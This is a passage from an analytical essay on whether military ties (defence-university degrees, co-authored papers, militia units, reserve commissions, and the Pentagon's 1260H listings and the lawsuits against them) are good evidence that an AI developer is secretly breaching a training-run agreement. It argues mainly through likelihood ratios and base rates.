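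Joske's report does contain one finding that favours the suspicious reading. It links at least 15 civilian universities to espionage, breaches of export controls or China's nuclear weapons programme, and four of the Seven Sons are among those implicated. If the 15 all belong to the 87 that Joske rated, the likelihood ratio of being one of the Seven Sons is

(4 ÷ 15) ÷ (3 ÷ 72) ≈ 6.4

Joske reasonably concludes that universities with strong military links are disproportionately involved in theft and espionage. This is one of the few areas where real cases can supply both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, which is well above 1.

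Several things limit how far this evidence applies to AI. Many of the cases are allegations, and investigators probably watch defence universities more closely than others. The misconduct is also related to the universities' ordinary work, because a university that designs missiles has an obvious use for stolen missile technology. Hiding a large training run is a different offence, and most universities lack the chips for it. The ratio also describes universities, and it would be smaller for the group of all companies that employ at least one of their graduates.

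### Where the graduates go

Joske found from the universities' own employment reports that more than 10,000 graduates of the Seven Sons enter the defence sector each year, just under 30 per cent of those who find jobs. The share is as high as half among those with doctorates. CSET studied 2019 graduates of 45 elite universities and counted only those hired directly by state-owned arms companies. It found 6,000, three-quarters of them from the Seven Sons.

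About 70 per cent of the Seven Sons' employed graduates went to work outside the arms companies, even though the Seven Sons supplied three-quarters of those companies' recruits. On Joske's figures, that 70 per cent is roughly 25,000 people a year, and Huawei and ZTE are among their top employers. A Beihang graduate who works on a shopping assistant is part of this majority, at least for now.

Employment reports show only where people go straight after university. To judge an AI company, an analyst would start with its current staff and trace where they had studied and worked, as the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, has done for DeepSeek. Zegart and Johnston (2025) found in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* that more than half of the company's researchers had never left China for study or work. Their summary gives the share with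 any American tie as only 24 per cent, most of whom had spent just one year in the United States.

*DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, Johnston and Zegart's follow-up, identifies 80 DeepSeek researchers with a past American affiliation. On average, they are the most accomplished group in the study. Most now work in China, including most of the 13 who spent at least five years in the United States, and the time they spent in the United States did not predict whether they stayed there. Nobody concludes from these 80 careers that DeepSeek serves American aims. If years in a country's universities do not even predict where a researcher will settle, a degree from a Chinese defence university is a poor guide to what a later employer intends.

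The main Hoover findings sort people by country. An analyst interested in military ties would have to match each researcher's university to a source such as the ASPI tracker, and would then face a problem of scale. Suppose, to invent a figure, that each researcher whom a Chinese AI company hires has a 2 per cent chance of holding a Seven Sons degree. The chance that a company employs at least one such person is

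1 − 0.98^n

where n is the number of researchers. With ten researchers it is about 18 per cent. With 200 it is about 98 per cent, even if the company has never given the matter a thought. "Employs a Seven Sons graduate" would then be mostly a measure of size. Among developers large enough to carry out a forbidden training run, its likelihood ratio could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.98, or 1.02.

The proportion of staff from defence universities would be a better measure. If a third of a company's researchers came from Northwestern Polytechnical University, that would need explaining. The company might be working on a defence project, or it might have a founder who studied there and an office in Xi'an, where the university is.

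### Who writes papers with whom

Joint papers are the easiest university tie to count, because databases list authors' institutions. The count depends heavily on which institutions the researcher treats as military. *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026) reports nearly 1,800 American papers co-written with 45 laboratories that the Chinese state designates as defence laboratories, between January 2019 and July 2025. Stoff had earlier counted about 27,000 over nearly the same period, some 15 times as many, by including any Chinese institution that belongs to the military or supports defence research.

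The narrower count is more informative because these laboratories exist to serve the PLA and the arms industry, and some are part of facilities that design and produce weapons. About a third of the papers involved just three laboratories, which study materials for military aircraft and spacecraft. Stoff and colleagues ask what would count as an unacceptable risk under American policy if it permits collaboration with a designated defence laboratory, a fair question for the agencies that fund the research. They are concerned with what the laboratories learn, though, and a paper on heat-resistant alloys can help a missile programme whatever its American co-author intended.

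The American co-author may not know who the partner is, because most of the 45 laboratories leave the word "defence" out of their official English names. Stoff and colleagues point out that a basic internet search would have shown that many of them are defence laboratories, so ignorance is a weaker excuse in those cases.

Sorting papers by subject does not solve the problem. Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021) found in *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* that Chinese lists of fusion technologies are broad enough to cover every field of science and engineering.

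Murphy's data on the Seven Sons suggests that most of these partnerships are ordinary. Between 2013 and 2022 the United States was their leading foreign partner, although joint papers with Americans began to decline in 2019. Most of their work has only Chinese authors, with the share ranging from about 76 per cent at Northwestern Polytechnical University to 90 per cent at Harbin Institute of Technology. Outside their own group and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Seven Sons tend to publish with institutions in the same city. Beihang and Beijing Institute of Technology write most often with Tsinghua and Peking University, which are also in Beijing. An AI researcher who trained at Tsinghua could easily have a co-author at Beihang simply because the two universities are in the same city.

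Co-authorship data also omits secret work, which matters a good deal for judging intent. More than 150 Chinese universities have clearance for classified weapons research, and Murphy notes that some of that research would never reach a journal. A joint paper shows that two groups worked together, usually a few years earlier, on something they were willing to make public. They may have gone on to work together in secret, but the paper is not evidence that they did. The list of authors also does not show who led the work or whether there was a formal agreement.

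### Pentagon money on American campuses

American universities have also long worked for the military. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, paid for much of the early AI research at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and the Pentagon still funds computer science at leading universities. Some universities run laboratories for the Pentagon. MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory, which develops radar, missile defence and other military technology. Johns Hopkins runs the Applied Physics Laboratory, which accounts for a large part of the university's research spending, and Carnegie Mellon runs the Software Engineering Institute. The University of California helps manage Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons.

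By ASPI's criteria, MIT and Johns Hopkins would score highly for their defence laboratories and work with arms manufacturers, but lower on government supervision, because no ministry appoints their presidents. Murphy suggests that future research compare Chinese universities with American ones that take defence money. Without that comparison, nobody can say how unusual the Seven Sons' defence spending is by international standards.

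Chinese universities are less open about their defence ties than American ones, which makes those ties harder to find. Lincoln Laboratory publicly describes itself as a defence laboratory. In Beijing, a physics centre called HPSTAR belongs to the academy that builds China's nuclear weapons, but Joske found no mention of this on its English website. A count that relies on English-language sources will therefore miss more ties in China than in the United States.

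Nearly all American frontier developers probably employ researchers from MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon or Berkeley. Counting a degree from a university with Pentagon funding as a military tie would therefore be even less useful to a Chinese analyst than counting Pentagon contracts.

The same loose standard would tie some American researchers to both the American and Chinese militaries. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, examined papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and had Chinese co-authors. More than 700 of them, just over half, involved institutions linked to China's defence research and industry. The committee sees these collaborations as a failure to protect American research, and it may be right, but few people would infer that the researchers were working for both sides.

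CSET found that 13 American technology companies set up training programmes with the Seven Sons in 2018 and 2019, mostly to train teachers and design courses in subjects such as machine learning and chip design. Google, Microsoft, Intel and IBM are among the companies whose Chinese subsidiaries or joint ventures worked with the Seven Sons. CSET warns that such work may inadvertently help China's military, which is plausible because some of the students will go on to design weapons. But the work is almost no evidence of Google's own aims, and sponsoring a course at Beihang is equally weak evidence of a Chinese company's aims.

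### From a degree to a shared laboratory

A university tie is better evidence about a company when the company chose it, it is current, and the work has few civilian uses. A degree usually meets none of these conditions, because the student chose it, often at 18 and years before the company existed, and most of what an engineering student learns is also useful in civilian work.

The University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, in Chengdu, runs its High Power Radiation Key Laboratory with the academy that builds the country's nuclear weapons. If an AI company joined such a laboratory, its managers would have to agree to it, and they would know who the partner was and roughly what the research was for. Few innocent companies would have this tie. Only 16.4 per cent of the university's graduates who found work in 2017 went into defence, so a company that merely recruits there has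 a much weaker tie than one that works in the laboratory.

Even a single laboratory can have a mixed record. A laboratory at Wuhan University has been accused of carrying out cyberattacks for the PLA. It has also worked with an Australian university, where one of its associate professors spent time in 2010 on a project with Australian government funding. If the accusation is true, the laboratory is a serious concern, but the professor's Australian hosts were probably doing cryptography.

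| Tie between an AI company and a university | Ordinary explanation | What the tie suggests |
|---|---|---|
| An employee has a degree from a defence university | The university trains thousands of engineers a year | Almost nothing about the company |
| An employee has written a paper with someone there | They work in the same field or city | Past contact on work that both could publish |
| The company sponsors a course or a general AI laboratory | It wants to recruit students | Little about military work |
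| The company takes part in a designated defence laboratory | Few, if it knows what the laboratory is | Military work, which a training-run agreement would probably permit |
| The company uses a large computing cluster that the university runs for the military | Computing power is scarce | A possible site for an undeclared run |

Only the last row bears on prohibited intent, and such cases are probably rare. Hunan University hosts Tianhe-1, a PLA supercomputer, but it dates from around 2010 and is far too slow for modern AI training. A newer cluster on a campus with top-secret clearance would be more relevant, particularly if a frontier developer's engineers had accounts on it.

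A tie can also be strong evidence of one party's intent and weak evidence of the other's. Joske describes a researcher from the Chinese institute that simulates nuclear warheads who published research on polymer-bonded explosives, the type that sets off a warhead's core, while at the California Institute of Technology. The US Office of Naval Research funded the work. The researcher's employer, training and subject all point towards weapons, so it is reasonable to think that the institute wanted the knowledge for its warheads. Caltech's name is on the same research, but it would be absurd to conclude that Caltech intended to help China build nuclear weapons.

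## Military personnel at AI firms

Unlike a university, which has little say over its graduates, an army can keep giving orders to an officer or reservist who also works for a technology company. A count of "military personnel" at an AI developer can mix people who must still obey a commander with people who left the forces decades ago.

### Who can still receive orders

| Person at the company | What the link could carry | Who can give the person orders |
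|---|---|---|
| Serving officer | Instructions, and secrets in both directions | The armed forces |
| Reservist or militia member | Instructions while on duty, contacts, and knowledge of the company's staff and equipment | The armed forces during training or mobilisation, otherwise the company |
| Civilian employee of a military institution, working as a visitor | Research methods, and instructions from a supervisor at home | The military institution |
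| Veteran | Experience and old contacts | The company |
| Former defence official on the board | Contacts, advice and a vote on the company's decisions | Normally nobody in the armed forces |

The person's job at the company also matters. A reservist who manages a large computing cluster could help hide a training run, while a general's former speechwriter in marketing could not. Public biographies usually give someone's past rank but are less likely to show who has access to the cluster.

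### Militia units inside Chinese companies

The best evidence that people at Chinese technology companies are under military orders concerns the militia, whose members keep their civilian jobs. Under Chinese law, the militia is part of the armed forces, alongside the PLA and the People's Armed Police. The militia is separate from the reserve forces, which the PLA organises and runs, though many Chinese sources use the two terms interchangeably.

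Green (2025), in *Mobilizing Cyber Power*, examined 136 Chinese militia units that specialise in computer networks. A local military office usually forms such a unit through an employer instead of recruiting individuals. Local governments and the PLA share authority over the unit in peacetime, and the PLA alone commands it in wartime. *Cyber Militias Redux* (Green, 2025), a shorter companion piece, compares such a unit to a hypothetical Microsoft team that belonged to US Cyber Command instead of merely helping it.

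Most of these units come from universities and state-owned telecommunications companies, but private cybersecurity companies have begun to form them too. Qihoo 360 has one in Beijing, led by serving military cadres and made up mostly of software developers and network researchers. The company surveys its staff every year to find people with suitable skills. Antiy Labs, in Harbin, founded a unit in 2018 that reportedly has more than 100 members, which would make it the largest in the country. Its members pose for photographs in uniform outside the company's headquarters, and the local PLA garrison sent Antiy a letter of commendation in January 2020.

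According to Green, the units protect communications networks, share warnings of cyberattacks, back up the PLA's own network forces and try to influence public opinion online. Some have the skills to attack foreign networks. During the pandemic, Antiy also used its data platform to help Harbin's city government monitor workers' health. None of this work requires a large training run. Qihoo 360 and Antiy have much closer military ties than a company that sold the PLA some translation software, and Green recommends that Washington treat them like arms makers, through sanctions or export controls. That may be sensible if the aim is to limit China's capacity for cyberwar.

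Militias also exist in companies with no connection to computing. A CNN analysis reposted by WebJosh found that at least 16 major Chinese companies had set up People's Armed Forces Departments within about a year. One was a privately owned dairy company, whose militia presumably had nothing to do with developing AI. In the Financial Times, White quotes a Rand analyst who found the revival "definitely surprising" because these departments had mainly belonged to the Mao years.

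Sixteen is a small number in an economy of China's size, so a militia unit is a rarer tie than a PLA contract or a graduate of a defence university. The share of China's frontier developers that have one is unknown. The National Defense Law requires enterprises to do militia work, but Green found little evidence that the state forces wholly private companies to raise network units in peacetime. Officials have proposed tax relief, cheaper loans and an advantage in government procurement as rewards for companies that volunteer.

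Many companies are reluctant to raise militia units. A local military office in Suzhou struggled to enlist just 20 employees of a communications company, because losing them for ten days of training would have disrupted its work. In one district of Shaanxi province, only 29 of 1,033 militia members had network attack or defence roles. A company that raises a large militia unit has therefore shown either some willingness to help the PLA or a strong interest in government contracts.

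If a frontier developer did have a militia unit, inspectors would want to know who was in it. A militia of engineers who schedule jobs on the company's largest cluster, with a serving officer in charge, would give the PLA a way to order a run and some control over who heard about it, whereas a militia of office staff who practise civil defence would not.

### The researchers whom America charged in 2020

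In July 2020 American prosecutors announced charges against four Chinese researchers for lying about their links to the PLA when they applied for visas. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Researchers Charged with Visa Fraud After Lying About Their Work* described the concealment as part of a Chinese Communist Party plan to exploit American universities. Visa fraud carried a maximum sentence of ten years. A fifth researcher, Guan Lei, a mathematician visiting the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), faced a similar charge.

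Juan Tang, a cancer researcher at the University of California, Davis, had answered "no" to the question on the form about whether she had ever served in the military. FBI agents found a photograph of her in uniform and articles that listed her employer as the Chinese air force's medical university. Her lawyers did not deny that she had worked there, but argued that she had been a civilian employee, that she had told the Davis programme about the job, and that "served in the military" could reasonably mean several things.

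The allegations against two other medical researchers were more serious. Xin Wang, at the University of California, San Francisco, had said on his application that his PLA service ended in 2016. According to prosecutors, he told border officers that he still held a PLA post and that his supervisor had instructed him to study the layout of the American laboratory so that China could copy it. Chen Song, a neurologist at Stanford, had named a Beijing hospital as her employer. Prosecutors said agents had recovered a deleted letter in which she called the hospital a false front for the PLA air force. Delaney reported that the indictment placed Song in a category of PLA staff called "civilian cadres".

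Only Kaikai Zhao, a graduate student at Indiana University, was working on machine learning. The Justice Department said he had served at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and attended an air force academy whose students are active service members. Either would be strong evidence of military service. In its announcement, the department did not accuse him of passing any research to China.

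In July 2021 the government dropped all five cases, starting with Tang's, days before her trial. By then judges had thrown out parts of two cases because FBI agents had not properly warned the researchers of their right not to answer questions, according to Axios' *DOJ drops cases against 5 Chinese researchers* (2021).

The immediate cause was an internal FBI report that Tang's lawyers had obtained, which The Scientist dates to April 2021. The report's analysts wrote that the visa question "potentially lacks clarity". According to Inside Higher Ed, they explained that the PLA's civilian cadre includes many doctors, nurses and other professionals who must sometimes wear a uniform, and whom the PLA may count as on active duty, but who do not necessarily think of themselves as soldiers. The analysts thought the PLA was almost certainly using some deliberate deception to get people into the country,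 but the FBI and the State Department often could not tell deception from an honest answer to a vague question.

Prosecutors disputed the report's value as evidence but doubted they could settle the matter before Tang's trial. They dropped the other four cases because the issues were similar and any prison terms would have been short, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. prosecutors move to drop cases against Chinese researchers* (2021). The defendants had also spent about a year in detention or under other restrictions. The dismissals did not establish that the defendants had no links to the PLA, and the letter attributed to Song would be hard to explain as a misunderstanding. But no jury tested the evidence, so the claims about Song's letter and Wang's instructions remain allegations.

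According to the FBI analysts, only two of the six people in the group, five under arrest and one still wanted, had any connection to technology transfer. That rate might be far above the rate among ordinary visiting scholars, but the analysts did not report the latter, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio. The six are also a small group selected by investigators, and a "connection" may fall short of an offence. On these numbers, even hidden links to the PLA usually did not involve the activity that the government feared.

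### The entry ban

Two months before the charges, the United States had begun to bar many researchers with weaker ties than these. A May 2020 proclamation (White House, 2020) suspended entry for Chinese graduate students and researchers who had studied at, worked for, done research for or received money from an organisation that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion. It exempted undergraduates and anyone in a field that would not contribute to military-civil fusion.

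The proclamation does not specify the organisations or fields it covers. Zwetsloot and colleagues assumed that it mainly targeted 11 civilian universities, including the Seven Sons, and all science and engineering fields. They estimated that it would block 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese students a year, or 16 to 27 per cent of those starting American graduate programmes in these fields. They had low confidence in the estimate, which is a forecast of the ban's scope and not a measurement of its effects.

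The US embassy in Beijing told Caixin Global (2021) that the ban affected fewer than 2 per cent of Chinese applicants for student and exchange visas. The two figures may be compatible, because the embassy's figure covers a much larger group that includes undergraduates and people in every subject.

Enforcement of the ban is also disputed. The House Select Committee on China concluded that the Biden administration had failed to enforce it. That cannot be entirely right, because Caixin Global interviewed a doctoral student in computer science whom the consulate in Guangzhou had refused a visa under the proclamation in June 2021, five months into Biden's term. The committee may still be right that many others got through.

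The best measurements of what happened to Chinese students come from *Building a Wall Around Science*, which used CVs and publication records to study the effects of rising tension between the United States and China. It found that ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes between 2016 and 2019, before the ban existed. The productivity of ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States fell by 8 to 11 per cent. These declines are large, but the study does not show how much the ban added to them or whether it kept any technology from the PLA.

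A government can defend the ban without claiming that most of the excluded students meant harm, because it might accept thousands of mistaken refusals to stop a few people from taking weapons research home. In that case, a refusal is not evidence about the person refused, so an AI company that later hires one of these students has not hired a suspected spy.

### Reserve officers and a retired general

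American frontier developers also have military personnel, some in senior positions. On 13 June 2025, the Army swore four technology executives into a new reserve unit as lieutenant colonels, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). They were Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, who had led research at OpenAI and was advising Thinking Machines Lab, a newer AI company; and Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir.

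An Army spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) that the four would help with "broader conceptual things", such as how to recruit and train people with technical skills. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) describes more concrete work, crediting them with influencing the analysis of munitions supply chains, investment in the Army's own arms factories, and strategies for autonomous systems and for defence against drones.

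In June 2026 the Army added three more officers: Dane Knecht of the internet company Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook's AI research laboratory. *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026) reported that ethics watchdogs were asking about conflicts of interest. The usual American worry about such appointments is that a company will gain influence over the Army, while the worry about a Chinese militia unit is that the army will gain influence over the company. Either could happen in either country, because a part-time officer who advises generals while running a technology company can carry ideas both ways.

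Meta's chief technology officer became a lieutenant colonel in the US Army Reserve in 2025. If Alibaba's took the same rank in the PLA reserve, many people in Washington would take it as proof that the company was an arm of the military. Analysts in Beijing are entitled to be equally suspicious of Meta. Such an appointment shows that a senior executive is willing to help the armed forces and that they value the help.

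The likelihood ratio limits how much an executive's commission in the unit can raise the probability that a developer is hiding a run. When the unit began, two of the five leading American developers, Meta and OpenAI, had a current executive in it. Even if every developer hiding a run had such an officer, the ratio could not be much above 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, which would raise a prior of 2 per cent to about 5 per cent. There is no reason to think that all violators would have one, since a reserve commission announced in an Army press release would draw attention they want to avoid.

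These commissions are also becoming easier to get. The Army has cut the time needed to bring in these specialists from more than 18 months to about six. *Navy Launches Recruitment Drive for Commercial Technology Experts* (Jamison, 2026) describes a national search for people to join an innovation unit in the Navy Reserve. As more companies have reservists on staff, having one will reveal less about a company's intent.

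Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. He had led both the National Security Agency, America's electronic spying agency, and US Cyber Command. A director votes on the company's strategy, so in one respect he has more power there than a reservist on the staff. But Nakasone had left the Army, and a director's legal duty is to the organisation he helps govern. He could offer OpenAI mainly his experience and extensive contacts.

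Nakasone's appointment also has an ordinary explanation. A company whose models foreign spies would like to steal has reason to seek advice from someone who has run spies and defended networks. A Chinese developer that feared Nakasone's old agency would have the same reason to consult a retired PLA cyber officer, and an American analyst should allow for that before treating such a hire as sinister. Still, OpenAI did win a Pentagon contract a year after Nakasone arrived, so an analyst who took his appointment as a hint of future military business would have been right.

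### Where most founders have served

Israeli law requires most Jewish citizens, both men and women, to serve in the armed forces from about age 18. Many then remain in the reserves for years. A typical Israeli technology founder is therefore a veteran, and often still a reservist.

Suppose, to invent a figure, that 90 per cent of Israeli AI companies have a founder who served in the military. Even if every violator had such a founder, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, which would raise a prior of 2 per cent to 2.2 per cent. If every company had such a founder, the indicator would not change the probability at all.

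In Israel, the absence of a military tie would be a poor guide to a company's intent, although it was more informative than the presence of one in the invented fused economy. Most Arab citizens are exempt from conscription, many ultra-Orthodox men have avoided it, and some founders immigrated as adults. An analyst who treated companies without a veteran as safer would mostly be sorting founders by religion, ethnicity and place of birth.

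Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, is famous for the number of technology founders it has produced. It picks teenagers for their ability with computers and trains them for several years. The same ability and training help people start AI companies, so its veterans would be common among successful founders even if none of them ever spoke to the army again. This limits what service in 8200 can show, even though fewer companies have a founder from the unit than have a founder who served at all, which makes the ceiling on the ratio higher. Current reserve duty in a unit that runs large computing projects would be better evidence, because a commander could still give the founder orders, but the unit is unlikely to tell a foreign inspector who its reservists are.

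## Court rulings on whether ties make a company military

When the Pentagon labels a company "Chinese military", the public usually sees little of the evidence. If the company sues, the government has to show a judge the documents it relied on. Several Chinese companies have sued since 2021, and the rulings are the closest thing to an independent check on how American officials interpret military ties.

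Most of these cases concern the 1260H list, which is named after the section of a 2021 defence law that requires the Pentagon to publish it.

### How a company qualifies

Congress first asked for a list of this kind in 1998, in Section 1237. *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, traces how the definition grew. At first it mainly covered companies that the PLA owned or controlled. In 2004 Congress extended it to companies linked to the PLA or to Chinese ministries, because it thought the old wording missed firms helping to modernise China's forces. Section 1237 also let the president use emergency economic powers against listed companies, whereas Section 1260H only requires the list to be published, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Other laws have since added penalties. For example, since 30 June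 2026 the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts with a listed company.

Section 1260H applies only to commercial companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. A company can qualify in either of two ways.

One way a company can count as military is through its relationship with a Chinese state body. The 2021 version of the law covered companies owned or controlled by the PLA or another organisation under the Central Military Commission, and companies that acted as their agents. In December 2024 Congress added companies "affiliated with" a listed body, which the amended law defines as being "in close formal or informal association" with it. Congress also listed more bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the commission that supervises state-owned enterprises, and the agency that coordinates weapons research.

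The other way to count as a military company is to be a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. A company can count as one if it knowingly receives state help through a science programme that military planners started, has premises in a fusion enterprise zone, or holds a licence to produce weapons. Affiliation with the industry ministry has counted since 2021. The 2024 amendments added affiliation with the state-assets commission or the PLA, and selection as a "Single Champion", a government label for leading manufacturers.

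A company with no direct link to the armed forces could meet several of these tests. The industry ministry regulates software, so every large Chinese AI company has to deal with it, although that may not count as a close association. Because Congress widened the definition, the Pentagon can list a company more easily, but others can learn less from the listing.

### The June 2026 list

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon released a list of 188 entities. The previous year's list had 134, according to the Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List*. The Pentagon had released a nearly identical list in February but withdrew it after about an hour. FDD (2026) links the withdrawal to President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The date of a listing may therefore depend on diplomacy as much as on evidence.

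Since the 2024 amendments, the Pentagon has had to publish a justification for each company. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives two grounds for Alibaba: it is "indirectly affiliated" with the state-assets commission, and its affiliation with the industry ministry makes it a fusion contributor. The notice gives the same two grounds for Baidu and SenseTime, another AI company. The entry for NIO, an electric car maker, is almost identical. For Tencent, the only ground is indirect affiliation with the PLA. For JA Solar, a solar panel maker, the only ground is state help through its designations as a "Little Giant" and a "Single Champion".

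These entries are of little use for comparing AI companies. Baidu's entry does not mention the company's joint laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group, which reportedly worked on command and control. That laboratory would be far better evidence of a military tie than the two affiliations. The list also omits iFlytek Digital, which won 20 AI-related PLA contracts in two years, and DeepSeek. A company may be missing because it does not operate in the United States or because officials have not examined it.

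### Alibaba's lawsuit

Alibaba told a Chinese state newspaper that it is "not a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy", according to Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026). Baidu and BYD also rejected their listings. Alibaba sued in San Jose, California, in June, arguing that the designation had "no basis in fact or law", that the Pentagon had reached it without a fair process, and that the company was losing American backers (Didi Tang, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, 2026).

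In July a judge granted Alibaba a reprieve, according to Dent's *Alibaba gets a reprieve from US Chinese military ban* (2026). On 26 October a federal judge ordered the government to stop enforcing a rule that bars the Pentagon from doing business with any company that lobbies for Alibaba, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026). Alibaba had reportedly dropped dozens of lobbyists after it was listed, and *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026) suggests that the order could help it fight the designation. But the order is about lobbying, and whether Alibaba belongs on the list is still in dispute.

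Outsiders can't judge the case against Alibaba until a court reviews the record, because the published entry gives conclusions about affiliation without the facts behind them. "Indirectly affiliated" could describe anything from a shared weapons project to a minor investment, and the facts in earlier lawsuits varied widely.

### From Xiaomi to Hesai

The Pentagon lost two early cases under Section 1237. In January 2021 it listed Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, citing the company's investment in 5G and AI and a state award to its founder, Lei Jun. In March a federal judge in Washington blocked the designation. He read "affiliated" narrowly, as requiring something close to control, and found that the evidence fell far short of showing that. The Pentagon agreed in May to remove Xiaomi from the list. By then, the same judge had also blocked the listing of Luokung, a mapping and navigation company.

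The 5G and AI evidence was especially weak. If investing in AI made a company military, every frontier developer in the world would qualify.

The Pentagon did better under Section 1260H. Hesai, a Shanghai company, makes lidar sensors, which use laser pulses to build a three-dimensional picture of their surroundings, mainly for driverless cars and driver assistance. The Pentagon first listed it in January 2024, citing an affiliation with the industry ministry. After Hesai sued, officials withdrew that decision and immediately listed the company again on broader grounds. They found that Hesai also received state help through military-linked science programmes, was connected to a fusion enterprise zone and advertised on military procurement platforms. They separately found that it contributed to China's defence industry.

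Hesai objected that the Pentagon still could not identify "a single connection" to the Chinese military, and that its reading of the law would cover almost any commercial company in China, including hundreds of American and other foreign ones. A district judge upheld the listing in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), concluding that the Pentagon had offered substantial evidence that Hesai met the legal definition.

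Of the four grounds, advertising on a military procurement platform is the most useful to an analyst because it suggests that the company wants military customers. A company may have chosen an address in an enterprise zone only for low rent or generous subsidies. But under the statute, any one of the four grounds can make a company a fusion contributor, so the judge did not have to decide how much each revealed about the company's intent.

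In June 2026, WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had successfully defended its use of Section 1260H in court. That changed in August, when courts ruled on three companies in 12 days.

### WuXi AppTec and the misread table

WuXi AppTec tests and manufactures drugs for other companies. About 70 per cent of its revenue comes from American customers, and most of its board members are American citizens. In its one-sentence published justification, the Pentagon said that the state-assets commission indirectly owned WuXi and that the company was indirectly affiliated with the defence-industry agency and the PLA. WuXi first saw the report behind that sentence when the government produced it for the lawsuit.

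Pentagon officials had based the ownership claim on web posts about an investment fund run by AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker. They took a figure of 5.32 per cent in the posts to be the fund's stake in WuXi, but it was the share of the fund invested in WuXi. WuXi calculated that the fund's holding was worth about $200,000, or 0.001 per cent of the company, while a 5.32 per cent stake would have cost about $850 million, more than 40 times the value of everything the fund owned. Chief Judge James Boasberg did not adopt these figures, because they came from outside the official record, but he called the Pentagon's reading "flat-out wrong".

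The two affiliation claims rested on a table of approvals for drug studies that used human genetic material. According to the Pentagon's report, WuXi had obtained approval for studies it conducted in partnership with universities under the defence-industry agency. In the table, however, most applicants were global drug companies, the studies took place at hospitals affiliated with the universities, and WuXi or a subsidiary appeared only as a "third-party laboratory". The supposed PLA link came from an entry in the same table for a study at the PLA's general hospital. The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk had applied to run that study, and a WuXi subsidiary was one of three outside laboratories.

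The University of Michigan was also in the table, as the applicant for a study at a hospital affiliated with Peking University. That is a more central role than WuXi's, and Boasberg pointed out that the Pentagon's logic would make Michigan a Chinese military company too. His comparison is a base-rate test because it checks whether non-military organizations appear in the same document.

Boasberg left open whether outside laboratory work could count as a close association, because the Pentagon had not examined what WuXi's work involved. He also doubted that the statute covers "indirect" affiliation, since "directly or indirectly" most naturally applies to ownership and control. He did not decide the point, but that reading could help Alibaba and Baidu, whose affiliation with the state-assets commission is also "indirect". The second ground for listing them, affiliation with the industry ministry,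 would not be affected.

On 7 August he granted a preliminary injunction, which blocks the designation while the case continues. In November the Pentagon removed WuXi from the list to comply with the order (Zhang, 2026, *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*). In its notice, the Pentagon reserved the right to list the company again on other grounds, according to *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026).

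### DJI and the 1,636 technology centres

DJI makes most of the world's consumer drones. The Pentagon has listed it since 2022, and DJI challenged the January 2025 listing. The appeals court in Washington decided the case, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, on 14 August (Garcia, 2026).

The public part of the Pentagon's case concerned DJI's recognition as a "National Enterprise Technology Center" by China's main economic planning agency. The Pentagon described the agency as part of the military planning apparatus because it also serves a national defence mobilisation body, and DJI did not dispute this. A news article in the record said that there were 1,636 such centres and that they enjoy tax breaks, state investment and cash subsidies of up to 5 million to 15 million yuan.

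DJI replied that the article showed only that it could apply for these benefits. Judge Garcia, writing for the court, thought the Pentagon could reasonably infer that DJI had received them, because the article said that the centres "enjoy" the benefits, because a company would normally use a tax break open to it, and because DJI had often sought other subsidies. DJI's lawyers stated that it had never received any help through the recognition, but this was not enough to overturn the inference.

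DJI also argued that it had been treated unequally, because Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan held the same recognition and made products with military applications, yet the Pentagon had not listed them. The court rejected the argument, in part because the record contained no evidence about what those companies did or whether they met the statute's other tests. It also found that the precedents DJI relied on concerned agencies that had decided similar cases differently. Nothing suggested that the Pentagon had ever considered Volkswagen and decided not to list it. If DJI were right, officials could not list any company until they had looked worldwide for similar ones and explained every difference.

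This is sensible as law, since a driver can't get a speeding ticket cancelled by pointing to other fast cars. But an analyst trying to infer DJI's intent needs to know about the other companies with the same recognition. If ten of the 1,636 centres were doing forbidden work, an analyst who accused a company on the recognition alone would be wrong more than 99% of the time. The recognition also seems to reward research, so a frontier AI developer might well have it whether or not it was hiding anything. If DJI is right about Volkswagen and Nissan, even foreign carmakers can get the recognition, and few people would conclude from it that Volkswagen works for the PLA.

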